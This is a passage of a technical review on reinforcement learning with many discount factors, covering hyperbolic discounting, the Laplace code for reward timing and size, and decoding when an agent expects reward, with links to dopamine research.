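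Their own explanation for preference reversals is uncertainty about when a reward will come. Suppose a blackbird can watch a raspberry bush worth 10, whose fruit should ripen on day 5, or a blackberry bush worth 14, whose fruit should ripen on day 10. Each has a 5% chance per day of ripening early, and fruit-eating crows create a hazard rate of 0.1 per day. On day 0 the blackberries are worth 7.0 and the raspberries 6.5, so the bird waits by the blackberries. Just before day 5, if nothing has ripened, the raspberries are worth 10 and the blackberries 9.3. More of the blackberries' value came from the chance of ripening early, and much of that chance has gone. Here the reversal is a sensible response to evidence about timing, and it depends on the spread of possible reward times as well as the average reward at each step.

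### A hyperbola as an average of exponentials

Temporal-difference learning can't learn a hyperbolic value directly, but a bank of exponential values can supply one. Average γ^(kt) over all γ between 0 and 1:

∫ γ^(kt) dγ = [γ^(kt+1)/(kt+1)] from 0 to 1 = 1/(1+kt)

With k = 1, a reward one step away has weight ∫γ dγ = 1/2, and a reward two steps away has weight ∫γ² dγ = 1/3. Each γ^k acts as an ordinary discount factor, so the hyperbolic value of a state is the average of the values learned at all the discount factors γ^k.

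An equivalent form keeps γ^t but weights the discount factors unequally, by w(γ) = (1/k)γ^(1/k−1). Fedus and colleagues obtain it by substituting γ = e^(−λ) in Sozou's integral, which turns a belief about hazard rates into a weighting of discount factors. With k = 0.05, the weight is 20γ^19, and half of the total weight lies above γ = 0.966. Other beliefs give other discounts. For example, if every hazard rate between 0 and k is equally likely, the discount is (1 − e^(−kt))/(kt).

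The average can be infinite. A reward of 1 on every step has a finite value at any γ below 1, but its hyperbolic value with k = 1 is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. Fedus and colleagues therefore consider only tasks that end.

Averaging also discards the timing of rewards. With k = 1, a reward of 1 after one step and a reward of 2 after three steps both have a hyperbolic value of 0.5. An agent that acts on this value has the same ambiguity as an agent with a single exponential value, even if the underlying bank could separate the two cases.

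### Micro-agents that vote

Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, proposed that animals might discount hyperbolically in just this way. Their simulated animal consists of many micro-agents. Each has its own discount factor, drawn at random between 0 and 1, its own table of values, and its own guess about which state the world is in and how long it has been there. When a micro-agent moves from state s to state s′ after a time d, it computes its own prediction error:

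δ = γ^d (r + V(s′)) − V(s)

Each micro-agent then corrects its own table. Because the animal can take only one action at a time, the model combines the micro-agents' values. For each action, it adds up the reward and next value that every micro-agent assigns to the outcome, then picks one action with probability proportional to its total. It also chooses at random some of the time, often at first and less with experience, so that it tries every action.

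Kurth-Nelson and Redish tested the model on a procedure that the psychologist James Mazur devised for pigeons. One lever gives a small reward R₁ after a delay D₁ and another gives a larger reward R₂ after a delay D₂. The experimenter holds both rewards and one delay fixed and varies the other delay until the animal picks the two levers equally often, then repeats this for other fixed delays. If the animal discounts hyperbolically, the two values are equal when

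D₂ = (R₂/R₁) D₁ + (R₂/R₁ − 1)/k

so a graph of D₂ against D₁ is a straight line whose slope is the ratio of the rewards. For an exponential discounter the slope is always 1. When the larger reward is twice the size, the exponential discounter accepts the same extra wait wherever the small reward lies, while the hyperbolic one accepts two more steps of delay for each step added to the small reward's delay. The simulated choices, counted over 300 trials for each set of delays, gave slopes equal to the ratio of the rewards and roughly the intercepts that the formula predicts.

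The average of uniformly spread exponentials is a hyperbola, so the simulation mostly confirms that voting preserves the average. In a more informative test of where the averaging takes place, Kurth-Nelson and Redish compared a world in which the animal waits in one state for ten time steps with a world in which it passes through ten states lasting one step each. The wait is the same, so the discount should be too. A single learner that discounts each transition of t time steps by 1/(1+t) gives the reward a weight of 1/11 in the first world but (1/2)^10, about 0.001, in the second, where it effectively discounts exponentially with γ = 0.5. Micro-agents that share one table of values have the same problem, because the table averages their discounts at every step. Only micro-agents with separate tables discounted hyperbolically in both worlds.

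So the agent has to keep the values separate until it chooses an action. Decoding them also requires this, since a bank that the agent merges at every step no longer contains values at different discount factors.

The average of 200 micro-agents fitted a hyperbola almost perfectly, and the model's general behaviour was unchanged with as few as ten. Drawing more of the discount factors from near 1 slowed the overall discounting, and drawing more from near 0 sped it up. Kurth-Nelson and Redish suggest that a shift toward 0 might account for the steep discounting of smokers, problem gamblers and drug users. Any finite set of exponentials eventually departs from a hyperbola, so the theory is testable in principle, though only with very large data sets. Kurth-Nelson and Redish compare this to research on memory, where forgetting once seemed hyperbolic but later turned out to fit a sum of exponentials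 better.

The model's information about timing comes from the world model that Kurth-Nelson and Redish supplied, not from inverting the bank. Each micro-agent has a copy of this world model, which includes how long each state tends to last, and uses it to guess when the next transition is due. If an expected reward fails to arrive, the micro-agents move to the reward state anyway, and the model produces a negative prediction error at the usual time of reward, as dopamine neurons do.

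### Pathworld

A network can't learn infinitely many values, so Fedus and colleagues chose a finite set of discount factors and replaced the integral by a sum:

Q_hyp(s, a) ≈ Σ (γ_(i+1) − γ_i) w(γ_i) Q_i(s, a)

Each Q_i is an ordinary Q-value learned at γ_i. In the test problem, Pathworld, the agent makes a single choice among several paths. Path i is i² steps long and gives a reward of i at the end. At the start of each test episode, the environment draws a hidden hazard rate λ from an exponential distribution with mean 0.05, then kills the agent with probability 1 − e^(−λ) at each step. The agent trains without hazard but with hyperbolic discounting at k = 0.05.

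The true value of path i is i/(1 + 0.05i²). The table below compares it with the values that single discount factors give for some of these paths.

| Path | Steps | True value | Value at γ = 0.975 | Value at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.67 | 1.81 | 1.92 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.22 | 2.67 | 3.41 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.22 | 2.66 | 3.89 |
| 7 | 49 | 2.03 | 2.02 | 4.28 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.67 | 0.80 | 3.66 |

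At γ = 0.975, the agent overvalues the mid-length paths and badly undervalues the longest, but it still picks a best path. At γ = 0.99, it picks a path that is too long. The hyperbolic estimate had a mean squared error of 0.002 across the paths, compared with 0.566 for the best single discount factor and 1.46 to 2.81 for the others.

That margin depends on knowing the distribution of hazards. When Fedus and colleagues gave the agent the wrong k, its error rose to 0.493 for k = 0.1, 0.814 for k = 0.025 and 1.281 for k = 0.2, and the last two were worse than the error of the best single discount factor. When the true hazard came from a uniform distribution with the same mean, the hyperbolic agent's error was 0.235, slightly lower than the 0.266 for γ = 0.975, while a poorly chosen γ of 0.99 had an error of 4.029.

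Pathworld is an easy case for decoding because the agent makes no decisions after choosing a path, so every Q-value for that path describes the same future. Path 4 has Q-values of 0.741 at γ = 0.9 and 3.406 at γ = 0.99, and the two-discount formula correctly returns a reward of 4 after 16 steps. The agent doesn't do this calculation when choosing a path and uses only the weighted sum of Q-values.

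Schultheis and colleagues criticise the approach because its policy is static, so the action depends on the state but not on how long the agent has been alive. By Sozou's argument, the policy should change over time because the expected hazard falls with every step the agent survives. In the continuous-time method of Schultheis and colleagues, a neural network learns the value as a function of state and elapsed time, from an equation that uses the current expected hazard rate.

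### The Atari agent and its auxiliary heads

Fedus and colleagues then tested Atari games, starting from Rainbow, a strong agent that combines Q-learning with several later improvements. They replaced its neural network's single output with ten, called heads. The heads share all the layers that process the screen, and each adds one small layer that computes Q-values for its own discount factor. The hyperbolic version, Hyper-Rainbow, chooses actions using the weighted sum of the heads' Q-values. It scored higher than Rainbow on 14 of 19 randomly chosen games, with three training runs, or seeds, per game.

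This comparison changes two things, since Hyper-Rainbow both learns ten values and acts hyperbolically. To separate them, Fedus and colleagues built Multi-Rainbow, which learns the same ten values but acts only on the head with the largest discount factor. It did nearly as well as Hyper-Rainbow, with no significant difference between them. They concluded that the gain came from learning at many horizons as an auxiliary task, an extra prediction that improves the shared layers during training even if the agent never uses it.

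Across 60 games, Multi-Rainbow's final score was higher than Rainbow's in 39, lower in 18 and equal in three. On *Seaquest* the score rose from about 11,800 to 65,000, and on *Private Eye* it fell from about 21,600 to 900. With only three seeds per game, much of the difference in any single game may be due to chance. The extra heads also caused problems with prioritised replay, in which the agent trains more often on experiences that gave large prediction errors. Setting the priorities by averaging the errors of all ten heads hurt performance on four of ten games. Using only the error of the largest-γ head appeared to work better in preliminary runs.

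The experiment is weaker evidence about hyperbolic discounting than about auxiliary tasks, and the settings suggest why. Fedus and colleagues capped the largest discount factor at 0.99 to keep learning stable, and they list an exponent of 0.01, which appears to be k. With k = 0.01, an exact hyperbolic discount puts 63% of its weight on discount factors above 0.99, where the agent had no heads. Cutting the integral off at 0.99 multiplies the hyperbola by 0.99^t, apart from a constant. A reward 100 steps away would then count for 18% of an immediate one, against 37% for the plain exponential at γ = 0.99, so the agent meant to be hyperbolic was more short-sighted than the exponential one. Fedus and colleagues give another reason for the lack of a difference, that Atari games contain little of the uncertain hazard that makes hyperbolic discounting useful.

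The later paper *Efficient Multi-Horizon Learning for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* describes a deeper network in the same family, tested on Procgen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. The agent learns at several horizons and uses either exponential or hyperbolic discounting to estimate how much better each action is than the alternatives. Another later work, the thesis *Non-exponential reward discounting in deep reinforcement learning*, adds a second parameter to the hyperbolic discount and also applies hyperbolic discounting to groups of agents.

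### Whose future the heads describe

Decoding the ten Q-values of Multi-Rainbow's chosen action might reveal when the agent expects reward. But nine of the ten heads that produce these values don't directly affect what the agent does, and deleting them after training would leave every action unchanged. Hyper-Rainbow chooses actions using a sum over all its heads, so deleting any one of them could change its choice. The two agents play about equally well, so an inspector couldn't tell them apart by their scores.

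The nine idle heads are still relevant to behaviour because they shaped the shared layers that the acting head reads from. A feature of the screen that helps predict reward at a short horizon may also help the acting head. That would be a reason to look for timing information in the shared layers, but it isn't evidence that the agent acts on a prediction of when reward will come.

Decoding also requires all the heads to describe one policy, and it is unclear whether they do. According to the appendix to Fedus and colleagues' paper, the head with the largest γ controls Multi-Rainbow's actions, but this determines only how the agent behaves. For the learning targets, the paper refers only to standard Q-learning, which usually means that each head's target uses the next action with the highest value under that head. The head with the largest γ would then learn about the policy the agent follows,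 and the other nine would learn about more impatient policies that the agent never carries out. However, the mathematical sections write every Q-value with the same policy π, as their weighted sum requires. The two descriptions agree only where all the heads prefer the same action, and the paper does not report how often they do.

Even if the policies matched, this bank would be poorly suited to decoding. If the other nine discount factors follow the formula that the appendix gives for the largest, the smallest is about 0.97, and all ten effective horizons lie between roughly 33 and 100 steps. Moving a reward from step 5 to step 6 changes the value at γ = 0.97 by 0.026, well under half the change at a better-chosen discount factor. The longest horizon is also far shorter than a game, which can last 27,000 steps.

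### Learned weights over horizons

In a hyperbolic agent, k determines the weights on the discount factors, and they never change. Samiei and colleagues instead have the agent learn the weights, which can differ from state to state. Their agent stores Q-values in ten tables. A small gating network takes the current state and outputs ten positive weights that sum to 1, and the agent acts on the weighted sum of the ten Q-values.

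All ten tables learn values for the same policy. Each uses Expected SARSA, a form of temporal-difference learning whose target averages the next Q-values over the agent's probabilities of choosing each next action. Those probabilities come from the weighted sum, so the tables satisfy the same-policy condition once the policy has settled. However, the state includes only the agent's position and orientation, so the tables can't represent which rewards the agent has already collected. A decoded schedule would therefore average over grids with more and fewer rewards left.

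The gating network learns from a prediction error of its own, computed for the weighted sum with no discounting at all:

δ = r + Q_mix(next) − Q_mix(now)

If δ is positive, the weighted sum was too low, and the update shifts weight towards the tables whose Q-values are higher than the sum. If δ is negative, weight moves the other way. Samiei and colleagues prove a theorem that this process finds the best horizon, but one of its assumptions, that the best horizon's table has the smallest undiscounted error, is hard to justify. A table with fully learned values satisfies Q = r + γQ(next), so its undiscounted error is (1 − γ) times the next value. This error is zero at γ = 1, whether or not that horizon gives the best behaviour. It is also close to zero for a very short horizon when all rewards are far away, because the values are nearly zero. The support for the method therefore comes from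 the experiments.

In these experiments, the agent faced three tasks in sequence, with 4,000 episodes of each and ten seeds in all. In the first it collected 40 scattered rewards, and in the second it had to reach a distant goal past lava. The third, Four Rooms, had eight small rewards of 0.5 each and a jackpot of 36 that vanished after 2,116 steps. A single horizon of 128 steps did best on Four Rooms, with 32 and 64 close behind.

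On the collecting task, the gating network put most of its weight on horizons of 2 to 32 steps, which had also done best when tested singly. On the goal task, it shifted weight to the longer horizons that suited that task, except in two seeds. The weighting was less successful in Four Rooms. Samiei and colleagues describe nine of the ten seeds: the network settled on the 128-step horizon in two, 64 steps in one and 32 in another, and in the other five it gave more weight to horizons that do worse on their own. Yet the agent reached the jackpot in every seed, including some where a single-horizon agent with the same discount factor failed to. It collected the small rewards less reliably, which Samiei and colleagues partly attribute to the poor weights. Total reward stayed between 36 and 40, about the same as with the best single horizons.

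Samiei and colleagues also helped the agent handle each change of task by resetting its exploration to the maximum and setting a learning rate they had tuned for the new task. They did not compare the agent with other methods that adapt the discount factor, and they say that more seeds are needed.

The learned weights show which horizons the agent relies on in a given state, not when it expects reward. An agent can put a weight of 1 on the 128-step horizon whether the reward is three steps away, three hundred steps away or absent. Some seeds reached the jackpot while favouring poor horizons, so the weights are not a reliable guide even to the agent's goal. Expected reward times have to be recovered from the Q-values, using the inversion methods that apply to any bank.

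The weights affect whether the agent uses a reward that a decoder finds. Because the agent acts on Σ w_i Q_i, a reward of size r after t steps adds r × Σ w_i γ_i^t to the action's total. Suppose the decoded schedule contains a reward of 1 after 10 steps and a reward of 5 after 100. If all the weight is on γ = 0.992, the near reward contributes 0.92 and the distant one 2.24, so the distant reward makes up most of the total. If all the weight is on γ = 0.938, the contributions are 0.53 and 0.008. The bank holds the same schedule in both cases, but in the second the agent's choice barely depends on the larger reward.

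## The Laplace code for reward time and reward size

A bank of values gives the average reward at each future step, so it can't distinguish a certain reward of 1 from an even chance of 2 or nothing. The Laplace code, which Tano and colleagues proposed in 2020, adds values that record how likely each size of reward is at each step. They thought the brain would struggle to implement existing ways of learning about uncertain rewards, so they designed the code as an alternative.

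### Learning a distribution of returns

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the distribution of the return, while ordinary methods estimate only its mean. If a reward of 2 comes after five steps with probability one half, the return at γ = 0.9 is either 1.18 or 0, and its mean is 0.59. Learning the distribution can also help deep networks collect more reward, which *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) attributes to better representations inside the network.

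One common version learns expectiles, which are means that weight the outcomes above and below them unequally. The learner keeps many estimates of the same return, each with one step size for positive prediction errors and another for negative ones. Equal step sizes give the ordinary mean. If the positive step size is three times the negative one and an immediate reward is 2 or 0 with equal probability, the estimate settles at 1.5, where the upward corrections (3 × 0.5) balance the downward ones (1 × 1.5). Together, estimates with many different step-size ratios describe the shape of the distribution. *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2020) proposed that dopamine neurons signal the prediction errors of such estimates.

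Delayed rewards complicate the learning rule. The prediction error of estimate i is

δ_i = r + γṼ(s′) − V_i(s)

where Ṽ(s′) is a random sample from the whole distribution of returns at the next state. The agent stores only expectiles, so before it can draw the sample it has to find a distribution that has those expectiles. This imputation step is a high-dimensional optimisation problem, and the agent must solve it every time it computes the errors. Tano and colleagues call the rule non-local because each error depends on all the other estimates. An ordinary TD unit needs only the reward and its own estimates for two states.

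Replacing the sample with the unit's own estimate, V_i(s′), makes the rule local but can give the wrong distribution. Tano and colleagues show this with quantiles, which are easier to interpret than expectiles and fail in the same way. From a starting state, the agent goes to A or B with equal probability. A always leads to a reward of 1, and B leads to 1 or 2 with equal probability, so the true probability of getting 2 is a quarter. Every estimate for a quantile above the median converges to 2 at B and 1 at A. At the starting state, its target is therefore 2 half the time, and it converges to 2. Half of the estimates are then 2, when only a quarter should be.

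Lowet, Zheng and colleagues, however, describe this family's learning rules as biologically plausible in their review *Distributional Reinforcement Learning in the Brain*.

### Thresholds on reward size

Every unit in the Laplace code is an ordinary TD learner with its own settings for sensitivity to reward size, discount factor and time horizon. Sensitivity determines what the unit receives as its reward. In place of r it gets f_h(r), a response that rises from 0 to 1 around a threshold θ_h. In the sharpest case the response is a step, 1 if r exceeds θ_h and 0 otherwise. The unit's update is then

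δ = f_h(r) + γV_{h,γ}(s′) − V_{h,γ}(s)

V_{h,γ}(s) ← V_{h,γ}(s) + αδ

and it involves no other unit's estimates. The average of a signal that is always 1 or 0 is the probability of a 1, so the estimate converges to

V_{h,γ}(s) = Σ γ^t P(r_t > θ_h)

This is the usual discounted sum with probabilities in place of rewards. Horde, a 2011 robot architecture, could have run such a unit as one of its demons, and a reviewer of the Laplace paper said it looked like a direct application of that line of work.

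Units that share a threshold θ_h but differ in discount factor form a bank of values. Inverting the bank, as for an ordinary reward schedule, gives the probability that the reward exceeds θ_h at each future step. Repeating this for every threshold and subtracting the results for neighbouring thresholds gives the probability that the reward falls between them, and so a separate distribution of reward sizes for each step.

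For example, the table compares a certain reward of 1 with an even chance of 2 or nothing, both after five steps. It gives their ordinary values and the values that units with thresholds of 0.5 and 1.5 learn.

| Threshold | Discount factor | Certain reward of 1 | Even chance of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (ordinary value) | 0.9 | 0.590 | 0.590 |
| none (ordinary value) | 0.99 | 0.951 | 0.951 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.590 | 0.295 |
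| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.951 | 0.475 |
| 1.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.295 |
| 1.5 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.475 |

The ordinary values are the same in both cases at every discount factor, but the thresholded values differ. The two-discount formula can decode the thresholded values because only one step can bring a reward. At the 0.5 threshold, it gives a delay of five steps in both cases. In place of the reward's size, it now gives the probability that the reward exceeds the threshold, which is 1 for the certain reward and 0.5 for the gamble. At the 1.5 threshold, the probabilities are 0 and 0.5. The certain reward must therefore lie between 0.5 and 1.5, while the gamble gives a reward above 1.5 half the time and below 0.5 otherwise. Showing that the gamble's larger reward is about 2 requires another threshold above it, say at 2.5, whose units would learn a value of zero. Closer thresholds let the code record size more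 precisely.

The ordinary value requires no inversion. For a given γ, it is the sum of the differences between neighbouring thresholds' values, each multiplied by the reward size between those thresholds. For the gamble at γ = 0.9, this is 0.295 × 2, or 0.59. An agent that chooses its actions from this sum uses neither the timing nor the distribution of rewards, although its units encode both.

### Simulations and decoders

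Tano and colleagues first tested the code on a four-step process. The agent received 2 or −2 with equal probability on each of the first two steps, and 1 or −1 on each of the last two. If those were also equally likely, every expected reward was zero, and so was every value in a plain bank. The Laplace code recovered the four distributions closely, but smoothed them because the simulated units responded gradually instead of in sharp steps.

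In another simulation, the agent had an even chance of a small reward soon or a larger one at step T. The distribution of returns doesn't determine T, because moving the later reward one step closer and multiplying its size by γ leaves the distribution unchanged. A distributional learner that stores only returns therefore has a similar ambiguity between size and delay to that of an ordinary value. The Laplace code represented the two possible rewards separately, each with its own time and size.

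After 1,500 trials the horizon shortened, which removed the later reward. The expectile learner had to relearn its estimates over many trials, while the Laplace code could give the new value at once by summing the decoded rewards only up to the new horizon. This requires the agent to have the new horizon as an input, whereas the expectile learner had to learn of the change from experience, so the comparison shows the benefit of storing timing more than a difference in learning speed. The simulations involve only prediction, and a reviewer asked in what sense an agent adapts if it has no decisions to make.

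For the full code, Tano and colleagues offset the shrinkage at longer delays by adding a step to their regularised inversion. They rescale the decoded probabilities at each future step to sum to 1 across reward sizes. A plain bank can't use this correction because its expected rewards have no known total. The rescaling restores the overall size but not the lost precision in time. It also enlarges errors. If the probabilities at some step have shrunk to a total of 0.1, rescaling multiplies any error in them by ten.

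Their alternative, the linear decoder trained from Post's weights, slides a short window along the list of values, ordered by discount factor, and computes each decoded probability as a weighted sum of the values inside the window. It uses the same weights for every position and threshold, which keeps the number of weights small. Tano and colleagues got good results with a window about a tenth as long as the list when they smoothed the values heavily before training. The decoder loses half a window of positions at each end of the list. With 300 discount factors, the number a reviewer counted in the simulations, that is about 15 positions at the nearest delays and 15 at the farthest.

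Neither decoder is used in learning. Laplace units converge even if their values are never inverted, whereas the expectile learner can't update without its imputation step.

### Rewards that depend on each other

A plain bank also omits how rewards at different times depend on each other, and thresholds alone don't supply this. Suppose a reward of 1 arrives with probability one half on each of the next two steps. A unit with a threshold of 0.5 learns 0.5 + 0.5γ whether separate coin tosses decide the two rewards or one toss decides both, so no decoder can recover the distribution of the total reward.

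The problem disappears when each episode contains only one reward, as in chess, where the reward comes at the end of the game. The probability of a particular return is then the sum, over all future steps, of the probability of receiving at that step the reward that would discount to that return.

For other tasks, Tano and colleagues add the time horizon as a third dimension. A unit with memory n waits n steps and then applies its threshold to a sum of rewards:

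R = r_t + γ̃r_{t+1} + … + γ̃^n r_{t+n}

Here γ̃ is the task's discount factor, which is separate from the unit's own γ. In the two-toss example with γ̃ = 1, decoding units with n = 1 and a threshold of 1.5 gives the probability that the two rewards total 2, which is a quarter with separate tosses and a half with a single toss. Rewards that are further apart require a longer memory, so if the linked rewards arrive at steps 2 and 10, no unit with n below 8 has both in the same sum.

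Longer memory also makes a unit learn later. It can't update its estimate for a state until n steps after the visit, and when an episode ends it needs another n + 1 updates, working backwards through the last states. Tano and colleagues compare these updates to the reverse replay of recent locations in the hippocampus, a brain area important for memory and navigation. A unit whose memory covers the whole episode and whose own γ is 0 learns the distribution of the total directly, but it has to wait for the outcome, which TD learning was meant to avoid.

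The sums also use a γ̃ fixed in advance, so they give the distribution of returns for only one task discount. Tano and colleagues describe another variant that works for any discount, but leave a practical way of computing it to future work.

### The code and dopamine recordings

Dabney and colleagues made a strong argument for expectiles by decoding the distribution of rewards that animals had received from the responses of their dopamine neurons. Each reward was one of seven equally likely sizes. To decode the distribution, they assigned each neuron an expectile using its reversal point and its asymmetry. The reversal point is the reward size at which the neuron's response changes from negative to positive. The asymmetry compares the slopes of the response above and below that point.

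Tano and colleagues applied the same kind of decoder to simulated Laplace units whose thresholds clustered around the common reward sizes. It recovered the distribution about as well as it did from real expectile units. At the time of reward, a Laplace unit's error is f_h(R) − V_h for a reward of size R. If the unit has a low threshold, most rewards exceed it, so V_h is near 1 and the response curve is mostly below zero. The curve crosses zero at a small reward, and its steep part is on the negative side. Units with high thresholds show the opposite pattern. Reversal point and asymmetry therefore rise together, as they do for expectiles, so successful decoding is not evidence for one code over the other.

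The codes make different predictions about how responses change when an animal comes to expect a reward. In the Laplace code, the whole response curve moves down by V_h and keeps its shape, whereas in the expectile code, the reversal point moves and the asymmetry stays the same. According to Tano and colleagues, the recordings that Dabney and colleagues decoded show the downward shift. That supports thresholds on reward size, but it gives no evidence about the discount dimension, because the responses came at the moment of reward, when a unit's discount factor makes no difference. Tano and colleagues suggest a test that involves both, in which a reward is delivered earlier than usual. V_h is then smaller by a factor that depends on γ, and the asymmetry should increase under the Laplace code only.

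*Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* found the same link between value predictions and asymmetry in single neurons of the primate anterior cingulate cortex, a frontal brain region. That link is consistent with either code. The study also found that neurons differ in how fast they learn from positive and negative errors. This is harder to reconcile with Laplace units, whose learning rule uses the same step size for both.

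### Size, clarity and later work

The full code needs on the order of N³ units, where expectiles need N. A conference reviewer of Tano and colleagues' paper calculated that 20 reward sizes, 100 memory lengths and 300 discount factors would require about 600,000 dopamine neurons. The reviewer took this to suggest that the brain would have to use fewer values along at least one dimension, which would limit what it could learn. The same reviewer asked how neurons with different discount factors would keep their thresholds matched, since the decoding needs a full set of discounts at each threshold. This is a gap in the claim of locality, because the learning rule is local but the simulations place the thresholds near the common rewards without a mechanism that would move them there together.

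The reviewers' main complaint was the writing. One of the three called the paper very well written, though dense, but lowered their score slightly after discussion with the others. Another said the draft didn't define the Heaviside step function and should have stated at the start that the policy is fixed. The meta-reviewer had "serious concerns about the legibility of the paper" and accepted it on the understanding that it needed significant editing. The published version defines the step function and has a background section on both kinds of TD learning.

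The most direct follow-up on the discount dimension is the dopamine study by Masset and colleagues, who include Tano and Pouget. They found that a model in which the neurons share a single value function explained one of their experiments about as well as a model with separate value functions. This matters for the Laplace code because its decoders need separate values. A related method, time-magnitude reinforcement learning (Sousa, 2024), learns the joint distribution of reward size and time with a code that adapts to the rewards in the environment.

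## A simulated maze agent that reports when reward will come

Tano and colleagues decoded their simulated values with methods based on the Laplace transform. In simulations that accompany their recordings from mice, Masset and colleagues trained a small neural network to answer questions about an upcoming reward. The network's only inputs were an agent's values at a single state, learned with at most three discount factors.

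### The track and the decoder

The agent walks along a track of 15 states and makes no choices. The first state is a cue, and there is one reward somewhere along the track. The size and time of the reward stay fixed during an episode and change between episodes.

In each episode, the agent first learns the cue's value from scratch by temporal-difference learning, with a separate table for each of three discount factors (0.6, 0.9 and 0.99). A decoder network with one hidden layer of 32 units then takes these values and chooses an answer, such as a reward time of seven steps, from a list. The decoder learns only from whether its answer was right. Masset and colleagues preferred this method to supervised learning, which needs a teacher who knows the correct answer. They trained a decoder for each task over 2,000 episodes.

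They also varied the agent's learning rate slightly around 0.1 and the number of updates between 59 and 99 in the tasks where learning was meant to finish. Without this noise, a decoder could memorise the exact value that each combination of size and time produces.

The agent with "one discount" also had three values, all learned with the same discount factor. Masset and colleagues tested three such sets of values, one for each discount factor, and reported the best. The decoder therefore always had three inputs, so any advantage of three different discounts comes from their diversity. Three different discounts beat the best identical ones in all four tasks, though the paper charts the accuracies for one, two and three discounts without printing the numbers.

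### Task 1: reward time whatever the size

The reward comes after 1 to 15 steps and has a size from 1 to 10. The decoder has to report when the reward will come, and random guessing would be right 7% of the time.

With one discount factor, some of these rewards can have exactly the same value. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 9 after four steps and a reward of 10 after five steps are both worth 5.90. At γ = 0.6, a reward of 3 after four steps and a reward of 5 after five steps also have equal values. No two rewards match exactly at γ = 0.99, but a reward of 9 after one step is worth 8.91 and a reward of 10 after eleven steps is worth 8.95, and noise in learning could hide a difference that small.

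With three different discounts, the ratios between the values depend only on the reward's time, and the two-discount formula relies on this. But learned values are inexact, and Masset and colleagues note in a 2023 preprint that precision depends on the number of discount factors. They used reward sizes up to 15 and half as many training episodes in the preprint, and reached the same conclusion.

### Task 2: a hyperbolic value

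In the second task, the decoder outputs the cue's hyperbolic value, R/(1 + 0.9t), for a reward of size R after t steps. Reward sizes range from 1 to 4 and times from 1 to 8, so there are 32 possible answers.

A single discount factor fails because rewards with similar exponential values can have very different hyperbolic values. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 2 after one step is worth 1.80 and a reward of 3 after five steps is worth 1.77, but their hyperbolic values are 1.05 and 0.55. Masset and colleagues attribute the success of three discount factors to the timing information in the learned values, since an agent that knows the expected reward at each future step can apply any discount.

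However, the decoder may not need to work out the timing. A weighted sum of the values at γ = 0.6, 0.9 and 0.99, with weights 0.62, 0.10 and 0.07, gives the hyperbolic value to within 6% at every delay from 1 to 8 steps. Fedus and colleagues' agent uses the same kind of sum with more terms. Some of the 32 answers differ by little more than 1%, so the decoder needs more precision than the three-term sum provides. Even so, high accuracy on this task is weaker evidence of decoded timing than high accuracy on the first task.

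### Task 3: reward time before learning has finished

In the third task, the reward is always 1, but its time and the agent's number of runs along the track both vary. A low value can then mean either a distant reward or little experience. The table shows the cue's values for two tracks, with a learning rate of 0.1 and all estimates starting at zero.

| Track | γ = 0.6 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
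| Reward after 3 steps, 10 runs | 0.0028 | 0.0093 | 0.0124 |
| Reward after 8 steps, 60 runs | 0.0024 | 0.0610 | 0.1307 |

The second reward looks much closer if we use only the value at γ = 0.9, because the agent has walked that track six times as often. Applying the two-discount formula to the values at 0.9 and 0.99 gives the correct delays of 3 and 8 steps.

The calculation works because unfinished learning reduces all the values of a cue by the same factor. Let V_k be the estimate for the state k steps before a reward of size R, and write it as Rγ^k F_k, where F_k is the fraction of the final value that the agent has learned so far. The TD update is

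V_k ← V_k + α(γV_(k−1) − V_k)

and dividing it by Rγ^k gives

F_k ← F_k + α(F_(k−1) − F_k)

The discount factor cancels out, so if the fractions start at zero and the step size α is the same for every discount factor, the fractions remain equal to one another after any number of runs. The values therefore already have the correct shape across γ, and only their overall scale is wrong.

In the four-state corridor, state A's estimate of 0.046 after four runs was ambiguous on its own. At γ = 0.99 the estimate would be 0.061, and the two values together give the correct delay of three steps. However, the formula gets the size of the reward wrong, giving 0.0625, a sixteenth of the true value.

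Masset and colleagues prove a more general version for tracks with several rewards. It requires the rewards to be positive and always come at the same steps, though their sizes may vary. It also requires the estimates at every discount factor to start from similar values and share similar learning parameters. Even small differences between learners can cause errors. If the learner at γ = 0.99 in the corridor had a step size of 0.4 instead of 0.5, the formula would place the reward about six steps in the past.

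Equal starting values aren't quite enough either, because the proof requires them to be zero. If every estimate in the corridor started at 0.1, the values of A after four runs would be 0.123 and 0.153, and the formula would give a delay of 2.3 steps. What remains of the starting value acts like small extra rewards before the real one, and it fades only with more learning. Tables that start at zero avoid the problem, but a deep network whose heads share layers doesn't guarantee equal starting values or equal learning speeds.

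The same idea applies to a branching maze, where the decoder has to report which of two branches is shorter. Each branch is 5 to 15 steps long, and the agent experiences it 1 to 99 times. An agent with one discount factor can mistake the more familiar branch for the shorter one, but the pattern of values across several discount factors doesn't depend on familiarity.

### Task 4: a value from one noisy run

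In the last task, a reward of 1 comes after one to four steps, and every state also gives a small random reward that averages zero. The agent walks the track once. The decoder must report the value the cue would have at γ = 0.9 after unlimited experience, when the random rewards have averaged out. This value has only four possibilities, one for each reward time.

The best discount factor for this depends on where the reward is. For illustration, suppose the estimate at each discount factor is the discounted sum of the rewards on that one run, and the random rewards have a standard deviation of 0.25. The table gives the large reward's contribution divided by the standard deviation of the random part.

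| Large reward after | γ = 0.6 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 4 steps | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

When the reward is close, the estimate at γ = 0.6 is the clearest because it includes little of the random rewards further along the track. When the reward is four steps away, that estimate includes little of it too. Masset and colleagues argue that only an agent with several discount factors can estimate when the reward will come and then rely on the short-sighted or far-sighted value accordingly.

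All three values come from the same run and contain the same random rewards, so the decoder might instead have learned to cancel part of the noise by comparing them. Accuracy alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Accuracy when the values are partly shared

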